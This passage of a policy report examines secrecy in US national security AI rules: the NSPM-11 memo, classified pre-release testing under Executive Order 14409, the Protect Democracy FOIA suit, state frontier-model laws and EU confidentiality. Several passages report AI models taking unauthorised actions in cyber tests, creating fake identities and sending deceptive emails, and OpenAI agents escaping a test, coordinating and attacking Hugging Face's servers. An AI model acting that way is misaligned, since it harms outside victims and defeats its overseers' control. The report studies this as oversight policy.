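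Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations saw more merit in the new approach. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes NSPM-11 as an attempt to combine speed with assurance. He says the Biden administration sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing, while the new memorandum brings testing in-house and makes reliability a condition of government contracts.

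The point about contracts is persuasive, because an agency can enforce a contract more easily than a voluntary commitment. The contrast on testing is less persuasive, because agencies already tested systems for their own use under NSM-25. Nguyen also expects the government to build up independent evaluation. NSPM-11 calls for a test range and standard methods, but it does not require evaluators to be independent of the agency that uses the AI.

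Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change between the 2024 and 2026 memoranda. Both keep people in the chain of command responsible for AI, and the Pentagon was already expected to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. But his main doubt is whether this White House will respect its own limits. Outsiders now have less evidence to judge whether it does, because waiver totals and guidance are no longer public.

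### Suppliers as a check on use

NSPM-11 also affects disputes between the government and its suppliers, which are an informal source of public information. Before the memorandum, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The public learned more about contested military uses of a frontier model from this dispute than from anything the 2024 framework required agencies to publish.

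Such disputes may become rarer. Agencies must now make sure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which national security missions depend, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a temporary exception. The military has good reason to want this, since a commander needs to know that a system will keep working. But a company that could lose its contracts has less reason to challenge a questionable use, and if it quietly accepts the government's terms, the public has no dispute to examine.

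Nguyen argues that Congress, not the executive alone, should set the limits on national security AI, and recommends writing the main elements of NSPM-11 into defence and intelligence legislation. This would make the rules harder for the next president to discard. Congress would have to add further provisions to restore the high-impact inventory and the public waiver totals, because NSPM-11 contains neither.

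## Classified testing of frontier models before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. The order set up the classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine the most capable models before release. Officials have since refused to publish the rules for developers who take part, although the order did not require the rules to be secret. Government testers published more about unreleased models in earlier years, though never much.

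### What government testers used to publish

In late 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on their pre-release tests of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports covered biology, hacking and software development, and compared each model with earlier ones.

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Since then, it seems to have published evaluations mainly of Chinese models. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites a September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models and a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so CAISI needed no agreement with the developer, and outsiders could repeat much of the work.

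CAISI had done far more testing than it published. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, so testers could measure capabilities that safeguards would normally block. CAISI's agreements with developers also allowed testing in classified settings. Much of the government's testing was therefore already out of public view when Trump signed the order.

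A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Republican senator Ted Budd then wrote to the national cyber director and the head of the White House science office. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. If the newspaper was right, the public will mainly lose reports like the two on DeepSeek. CAISI's other public work in 2026, according to NIST, includes a guide to monitoring AI after deployment and agreements with a non-profit and a federal purchasing agency.

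The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, has continued to publish awkward findings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that two models took against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The disclosure also reflected on the institute's own precautions, because it had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

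### How section 3 of the order works

Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a report in May that US spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, disagreed about who should test frontier models. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted both involved. In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), he also argued for a Commerce Department role in AI policy.

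Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was holding back because of its hacking abilities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, did not have access.

The order favoured the NSA by putting it, alongside the Treasury and CISA, in charge of setting up the new process by 1 August. Section 3 required the three agencies only to consult NIST and several White House officials.

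A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method of scoring them. The order's classified benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", and officials also had to set the threshold above which a model is covered. The White House did not include biology, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under the order, although NSM-25 had asked NIST to test for this danger.

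Before designating a model, the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order provides no way to appeal a designation, and under its closing clauses it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who complained about the hidden benchmark, also objected to the labeling. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," Koopman wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Koopman reads the order correctly, but the NSA would struggle to label an unreleased model that its developer had not let anyone test. The label matters less once the model is public, because it mainly triggers access before release.

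Developers can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Breaking Defense describes the 30 days as a period before public release that officials and partners share, but under the text, the government gets access first. The public release could come after the partners' access begins, so officials may have a model for more than a month before most people can use it.

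An earlier draft proposed a 90-day period. Trump refused to sign it in May, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

The last part of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models, but this does not limit the government's other powers. On 12 June, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. Parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In late June, OpenAI also limited distribution of its newest models to government-vetted partners.

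A legal note on Mondaq suggests that developers may find the voluntary framework close to mandatory, because refusing could harm their reputation and attract scrutiny. The export order makes this more believable, since every developer now knows how quickly the government can act. But there is no evidence that officials used export controls to force anyone into the framework, which they had not yet finished in June.

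### The framework that officials completed but did not publish

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not describe its contents or say who had seen it. Asked about secrecy, the official said that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that officials would not give a date for companies to start using it.

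Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the finished version with a larger group, which included Meta and Nvidia, according to Nolan, and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026). One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present for the discussion of the framework itself. The companies left out had no copy, and neither did most policymakers or researchers. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the EU declined to comment when asked whether it would be a trusted partner, and the United Kingdom did not reply to the same question.

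The public knows about the framework's contents only from unnamed people whom officials had briefed. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports that, by their account, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework apparently doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. This is hard to reconcile with the order, which uses a classified threshold for hacking ability to determine whether a model is covered. Perhaps the framework only tells developers when to approach the government, and the NSA then applies the threshold. If so, a company could not tell from the framework alone whether its model was covered.

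During the review, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The developer's staff would have limited access. Nolan points out that this would touch on a gap in AI rules, which often let companies use powerful models internally long before releasing them.

Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible. Testing late is more realistic, because late training can change what a model can do. But it leaves the developer little time to fix problems, and it casts some doubt on Sacks's assurance about delays. A company that hands over a finished model and waits 30 days has delayed its release, unless it had other work to do during that time.

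The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. This leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models worry Washington most. Their exclusion matters little, because they were very unlikely to volunteer models to the NSA, and the agency can download the models after release. The exclusion matters more for American open-weight models. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so a check before release would be more useful for these than for a chatbot that its developer can switch off. The administration wants American open models to spread, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports, and may not want to slow them down. Some companies that make these models worry that being excluded will lead customers to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

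### The NSA as tester and customer

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the frontier companies. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that Kosiba did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. "Access" could mean several things, including ordinary use of a company's online service, a copy on government computers, or security testing.

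The same article cites New York Times reporting that the NSA was already trying out versions of Mythos, both to test the defences of US military networks and to judge how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This gives the NSA relevant expertise, and few civilian testers could judge a hacking tool as well. It also gives the agency a second reason to want early access. Executive Order 14409 calls for conditions on how the government may use the models it receives, but those conditions would be in the unpublished framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA may take a model submitted for testing and use it in its own operations.

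It is also unclear which models have gone through the review and whether the review has delayed or changed a release. Conner (2026) also asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the public could lose some of what it now learns from the British institute, which was still testing the newest American models in July.

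### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The best evidence about the framework comes from a legal dispute over access to it. On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the companies taking part and the legal authority, and for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration set up under another part of the order. The group did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

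Protect Democracy asked for expedited processing, which FOIA gives agencies ten days to grant or deny. Only the cyber director's office addressed the substance of the request in that time, saying it would need more than 20 days because it had few staff to search for the records. The science office asked the group to resubmit its request by another route, and the other two did not respond in time.

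Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asked the judge to order a search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by the end of the month. It argued that the information would soon be out of date, because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months. Congress also had to decide whether to renew a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, on which GOLD EAGLE depended.

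The science office released the first records within two weeks: 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions: Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer.

On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request. The cyber director's office answered for all four agencies on 30 October and refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, which first reported the refusal on 2 November, describes it as coming despite an agreement in September. The refusal did not necessarily break that agreement. Protect Democracy's lawyer had expected an agreement on a schedule for producing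 records, which would not normally stop the government from claiming exemptions.

The government did have to provide a "Vaughn index", a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 60 pages.

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
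| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The list shows that officials were using the process by mid-September. They had treated at least one model as covered and had approved partners to use it before release. They had started approving partners in June, five weeks before they finished the framework, so the earliest decisions must have followed other rules or no rules at all.

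The list also names the draft executive order as the only record on the government's legal authority. The entry mentions discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. Protect Democracy did not sue the Justice Department, so that office may hold more records on the subject.

### Do the exemptions fit?

In its letter, the government invokes Exemption 1, which covers classified information, and claims that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is surprising for the framework, because a White House official had implied in August that it was unclassified, and officials had gone through it with company staff. Those staff may all have had clearances, or the White House official may have spoken imprecisely. Officials can also classify a document after someone requests it,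 but only case by case and with a senior official involved. A judge would probably want to know when they classified the framework.

Exemption 3 applies where another law requires secrecy, and here the government relies on the 2015 cybersecurity law. That law protects threat information and defensive measures that companies share with the government. It does not obviously cover rules that officials wrote or a list of approved customers.

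Exemption 4, for confidential commercial information, fits the 28 messages better. The government says the trusted partners come from customer lists that developers submitted in confidence. Naming a bank or water company with early access to a powerful hacking tool might also make that company a target. But officials could probably release the number of partners, or their industries, without identifying anyone.

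Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation, legal advice and communications with the president. It is a strong basis for withholding the draft order. Its protection for deliberation is a weak basis for withholding the framework, because courts have long held that an agency cannot use that protection for a policy it has adopted. The government may instead rely on the protection for presidential communications, which can extend to final documents.

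Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims by 6 November. The court can read the seven pages in private before it decides. Protect Democracy seems to have a reasonable chance of getting at least part of the framework, but judges usually defer to the government once it formally claims that a document is classified.

### Secret tests, secret results and secret rules

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test itself. If the tasks leaked, developers could train their models on them, even by accident, and the scores would mean little. Academics keep some benchmark questions private for the same reason. A realistic hacking test may also include unfixed software flaws or show which systems the NSA knows how to enter. But secrecy prevents most independent experts from checking the tasks or the scoring. Officials could partly address this by describing the types of task and publishing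 some examples they no longer use.

The reason for keeping results secret weakens with time. Foreign spies would learn from a high score which unreleased model to steal, and details of how the model succeeded could help criminals. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive information about models in federal systems may itself attract attackers. After release, rivals and researchers can run their own tests, so a summary score reveals much less. Publication still has a real drawback in a voluntary scheme, because developers might refuse to volunteer their models if they expected officials to publish bad results, although Anthropic and OpenAI accepted that risk in 2024.

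The companies best placed to exploit the rules have already seen them, so keeping the framework private mainly keeps it from smaller competitors, Congress and the public. Some passages might deserve protection, because a precise threshold could help a developer stay just below it and details of how officials store models could help a thief. Officials could redact those passages and publish the rest, including who chooses the trusted partners and what the government may do with a model. But the October letter claims that officials could not separate out any part for release.

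### The administration's reasons and the objections

The administration has said little in public to justify withholding the framework. The White House declined to comment to Axios, and the fullest explanation is the legal one in the October letter. The administration's supporters can fairly point out that the scheme is voluntary and that governments often keep agreements with companies confidential. NIST's earlier testing agreements did not provide for publication either, so the secrecy departs less from Biden-era practice than some critics imply.

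That argument is stronger for an agreement that affects only the people who sign it. The choice of trusted partners also affects their competitors, because a company with early access can fix its software or build a product weeks before them. An excluded company has no way to find out why it was excluded. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that secrecy leaves room for favouritism and accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies before. Public information neither shows favouritism in the selection of partners nor rules it out.

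Critics of the unpublished framework otherwise disagree about what is wrong with it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI rules, summed up the basic complaint in an online post: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes regulation, fears that officials are secretly building a licensing system more arbitrary than anything Biden attempted. Publishing the framework would help both sides judge whether the rules are too weak, too strict or neither.

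*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the industry's influence on the framework. Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House, wants to move oversight of frontier AI to a civilian agency, where people can see and question it, and co-sponsors a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would do so. A civilian agency would be easier to question, but the move might not make much more public unless the law also required publication. CAISI is already a civilian body, and most of its 40 evaluations did not lead to a published report.

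A voluntary scheme has gaps that publication would not close. The Congressional Research Service notes that large developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Without seeing the framework or a list of participants, members of Congress can't easily judge how serious these gaps are.

### What developers still publish

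Developers still run their own tests alongside the classified ones. When they release a new model, frontier developers usually publish a "system card" that describes the model's abilities, the tests they ran and the remaining risks. Some system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI have mentioned tests by CAISI or the British institute, usually in a few lines. The developer decides how much to include, except where a law such as California's sets a minimum.

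A company's system card cannot supply the test results that the order keeps from the public, because the company may not know how its model scored and could not lawfully publish a classified score if it did. The order also calls for nondisclosure requirements, which seem intended to stop officials from leaking a company's secrets. Because the framework is unpublished, it is unclear whether the requirements also limit what the company can tell the public about the review.

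Developers sometimes publish a great deal after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the failure. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. They used about 1,300 transcripts to work out how some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board, and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

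The public has no comparable information about any review under the order. But what it learned about the Hugging Face agents depended on OpenAI, which chose the investigators and gave them the transcripts, and on the attack having an outside victim. Protect Democracy points out that evaluators can't tell whether the government's review would look for the same kind of failure. The order gives some reason for doubt, because its benchmark measures how well a model can hack, whereas the Hugging Face agents were dangerous partly because they attacked a target nobody had given them.

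## Redaction and confidentiality in laws on frontier developers

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to publish safety information even when nothing has gone wrong. Neither law exempts national security work as a whole. Both let developers redact the documents they publish on national security grounds, but less conspicuous clauses, such as the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", probably keep more information from the public.

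New York modelled its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely on California's SB 53. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue and much of its wording.

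### What developers must publish

Under both laws, a large developer's safety framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages risks from using its own models internally.

Every frontier developer must issue a transparency report with each new or "substantially modified" model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and generally applicable restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, give the results and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

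The laws leave the level of detail largely to the company. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer can therefore keep a test result private by writing a vaguer summary, and it has to explain only the text it redacts.

### The grounds for redaction

A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer decides what is necessary and does not need either state's approval. In both states, the duty to explain a redaction applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so in an extreme case a developer could argue that even the explanation would be harmful.

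Neither law requires the developer to give anyone the unredacted text it must keep. The state attorney general could demand it in an investigation and sue over a document that doesn't comply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, so a researcher who doubts a redaction can't sue to challenge it, as a FOIA requester could. California protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a breach of the law to the attorney general.

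Deleting the words "national security" from these clauses would probably make very little additional information public. Federal law already forbids companies from publishing classified information, and a developer could usually withhold unclassified details of how a model helped to design a weapon on public safety grounds. Much of the remaining information is protected as trade secrets.

Illinois has gone further on outside review. Its law, SB 315, allows redactions on the same grounds, according to DLA Piper (2026), but will also require large developers to have a yearly independent audit. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of the published documents. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency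 receive only the redacted audit report, so an auditor hired by the developer may see more than the officials who enforce the law.

### Risks from federal activity

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk to exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government." The exclusion is narrow, but it isn't limited to national security. If the NSA lawfully used a frontier model to attack a foreign network, a developer would not have to assess the danger of that operation or include it in a transparency report.

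The exclusion applies only to the activity, so the law still covers the model. The developer must still assess whether criminals could use the model for hacking and whether it might escape the control of its developer or user. The exclusion also does not apply to unlawful federal activity, although a developer is poorly placed to judge whether a secret operation was lawful.

### Who sees incident reports

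California developers have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York will allow 72 hours, and the reports will go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers in both states must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The right to redact applies to documents that developers publish, not to these reports. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government. In California, these include the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, and officials must "strongly consider" risks to national security before sharing anything. New York officials may consider these risks but don't have to.

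Large developers must also send officials regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and California clearly exempts the internal-use summaries too. New York's exemption for those summaries cites the wrong section of the Act, apparently because the drafters moved the duty and forgot to update the reference. A court would probably still treat the summaries as exempt, since that was evidently the intention.

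Starting in 2028, New York's office will produce anonymised yearly totals like California's, and officials in both states must leave out anything that would compromise national security. The New York office can also make rules requiring further reporting or publication, including after an incident, so the state could reduce secrecy without a new statute.

The definition of an incident currently matters more than any of these confidentiality rules. California's SB 53 counts an event as an incident if someone dies or is injured after a model is stolen or escapes control, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents apparently met none of these conditions. *California's first AI safety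 law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law.

The state then sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The complaint made that figure public, even though SB 53 would have kept a formal incident report confidential.

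### What the EU receives and what it publishes

The EU Act requires providers to give officials more information but guarantees the public less of it. Providers of general-purpose models must document their tests for officials and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

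The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that gives the details. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk give the AI Office an unredacted safety framework and, by the time a model reaches the market, a report on its risks and safeguards. They may redact the model report only if national security laws that apply to them require it.

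That exception could affect American companies. If the NSA gave a developer classified results from its test under Executive Order 14409, the developer could not lawfully pass them to the EU's AI Office, which would then have to rely on the company's own tests.

Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Europeans may learn more from the documents California requires, because developers generally publish one system card for the whole world.

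Article 78 of the EU Act requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential to protect interests including trade secrets, source code, public and national security, and classified information. Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for documents under a separate law on public access, but that law has exceptions for public security, defence and commercial interests. An outsider is therefore unlikely to obtain a full model report this way.

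| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions | Full text to the AI Office; summary published where necessary, under the code |
| Who holds the text missing from public versions | The developer, for five years | The developer, for five years | The AI Office too, apart from redactions that national security law requires |
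| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

### A model built only for government customers

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models available only to US national security customers working in classified environments. The company said these models refuse less often when given classified material and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. The announcement gave no test results. That month OpenAI also said it would offer custom models for national security on a limited basis.

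Custom models differ from standard models that run on government networks, such as those that OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov let agencies run in their own Microsoft cloud. Moving a model to another computer doesn't change it, so the published documents about it still apply, although they may not describe the safeguards around it.

Supplying a custom model to an agency almost certainly counts as deployment in California and New York. Both states' laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, even if the model isn't released publicly. They exclude access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it gives the NSA an unreleased model for testing, but may have to when it gives the model to analysts for their daily work.

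A government version built from a frontier model is itself a frontier model, because the computation for the original training counts towards the threshold. It needs its own transparency report only if it is new or "substantially modified". Neither law defines that phrase, but each developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is large enough to require disclosure.

A company could reasonably argue that a version that refuses fewer requests, but has the same knowledge and skills, is still the same model. This seems a poor test when the risk is that someone will use the model to build a weapon, because refusals are one of the main safeguards. The company could reply that only vetted officials use this version, and that the laws exclude risks from lawful federal activity. Theft would still be a concern, since a thief would get a model with fewer safeguards than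 the public version.

The published safety framework must cover the government version of a model, because both laws apply it to the developer's frontier models with no exception for any customer. But the framework describes general procedures, so it need not name that version or reveal who uses it. A company that applied weaker procedures to its government models while implying that the framework covered all its models could breach the ban on materially misleading statements.

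Even a substantially modified government version doesn't need a separate system card, because the required information can form part of a larger document. A few paragraphs in the ordinary card could be enough if they summarised the government version's risk assessments. The card also only has to list "generally applicable" restrictions on use, so if an agency negotiates permission to use a model for something the company forbids to everyone else, these laws don't require the company to publish that permission.

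California's Act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, according to AGORA's copy of the law as enacted, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A contract that forbade the developer to acknowledge a model's existence would create such a conflict. An ordinary confidentiality clause might not, because the developer could comply with it by redacting the report.

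The clause refers only to contracts with the developer itself, so read literally, it would not cover a reseller's contract with an agency. Government customers also buy models through other companies. In 2024, for example, Anthropic made Claude available to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. New York's law has no such clause, so a developer there would have to rely on its right to redact, or persuade a court that federal law overrides the state's.

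The EU would treat the same version differently. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a model that its original provider develops further is still the same model, so the provider has to keep its documentation up to date. A version sold to a European ministry would probably appear in that documentation, which the AI Office could request, unless the government successfully claimed that this interfered with its powers over national security. A version that only American agencies can use isn't on the EU market and creates no duty there.

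### Are there any national security redactions?

It is unclear whether any developer has redacted a document on national security grounds under SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. California doesn't require companies to notify officials of their redactions, and no agency has to keep a list. Anyone counting them would have to read every framework and transparency report, including older versions that a company may have removed from its website.

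SB 53's redaction clause would not have applied to the redacted documents described in the OpenAI lawsuit, because they were for investigators. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders about security incidents. The complaint's introduction doesn't give OpenAI's reason for the redactions, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) has no response from the company.

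Sensitive results can also be missing without any redaction. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4 reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, tested the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks. The agency gave Anthropic only high-level results and guidance. Anthropic did not publish the results, and the system card has no blacked-out passage to mark their absence.

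SB 53 might do little to change this. It requires summaries of assessments that a company carries out under its own framework, and a company could argue that these don't include a government agency's tests. Even if they did, the company would have only the high-level results to summarise.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Federal action had not displaced the state laws by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three main attempts over the previous year, none of them a statute. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in March, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules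 would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state laws.

States can still weaken their AI laws without losing in court. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may have contributed, but California and New York might not do the same.

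California also allows federal rules to replace its own incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards, and a developer can then comply with that instead. The federal document doesn't have to require any report to California, so by designating one, the state could stop receiving incident reports. New York allows the same substitution but requires developers to send the state copies of their federal reports.

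The most serious federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced in the House on 23 July. It was referred to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any rules that protect the public more than the bill does.

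The bill would add "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the grounds for redaction, which already include national security. A developer could use the new ground to withhold much of what a reader would need to judge its safeguards. However, developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire federally licensed verifiers, who could see unredacted materials at any time. The verifiers would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Neither California nor New York requires this of anyone outside the company.

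## How much frontier model use and testing goes unreported

If the Department of Defense had to list its AI uses on the same terms as civilian agencies, the US inventory would probably be between 1.3 and 3.3 times as long as it is now. The range is wide because the department publishes no count of its uses, so any estimate has to start from contract records. The estimate covers only the United States because the EU's public register is still too incomplete for comparison.

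The extra entries would reveal less about frontier models than you might expect from their number. Civilian agencies describe most of their chatbot use only in outline and rarely publish anything about their tests.

### Military users of chatbots

The largest published figure for exempt use is more than 2 million users in one week on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the Pentagon's troops, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial chatbots. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes the figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not join until 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

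Officials have measured the platform's growth in several ways, and not always carefully. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from May, put the number of people who had ever used it at 1.3 million. By 26 June the total was 1.6 million, according to the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). He probably meant the running total, since otherwise almost everyone who had ever tried the platform would have been using it daily.

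Estimates of the department's workforce, including contractors, run from 3 million to 3.5 million, so the September figure means that 57% to 67% of the workforce used the platform in one week. None of this use appears in the federal inventory, because Congress exempted the whole department. Secrecy has little to do with the omission, since GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified data, and Vincent's source at OpenAI mentioned filling in travel forms as one of the tasks.

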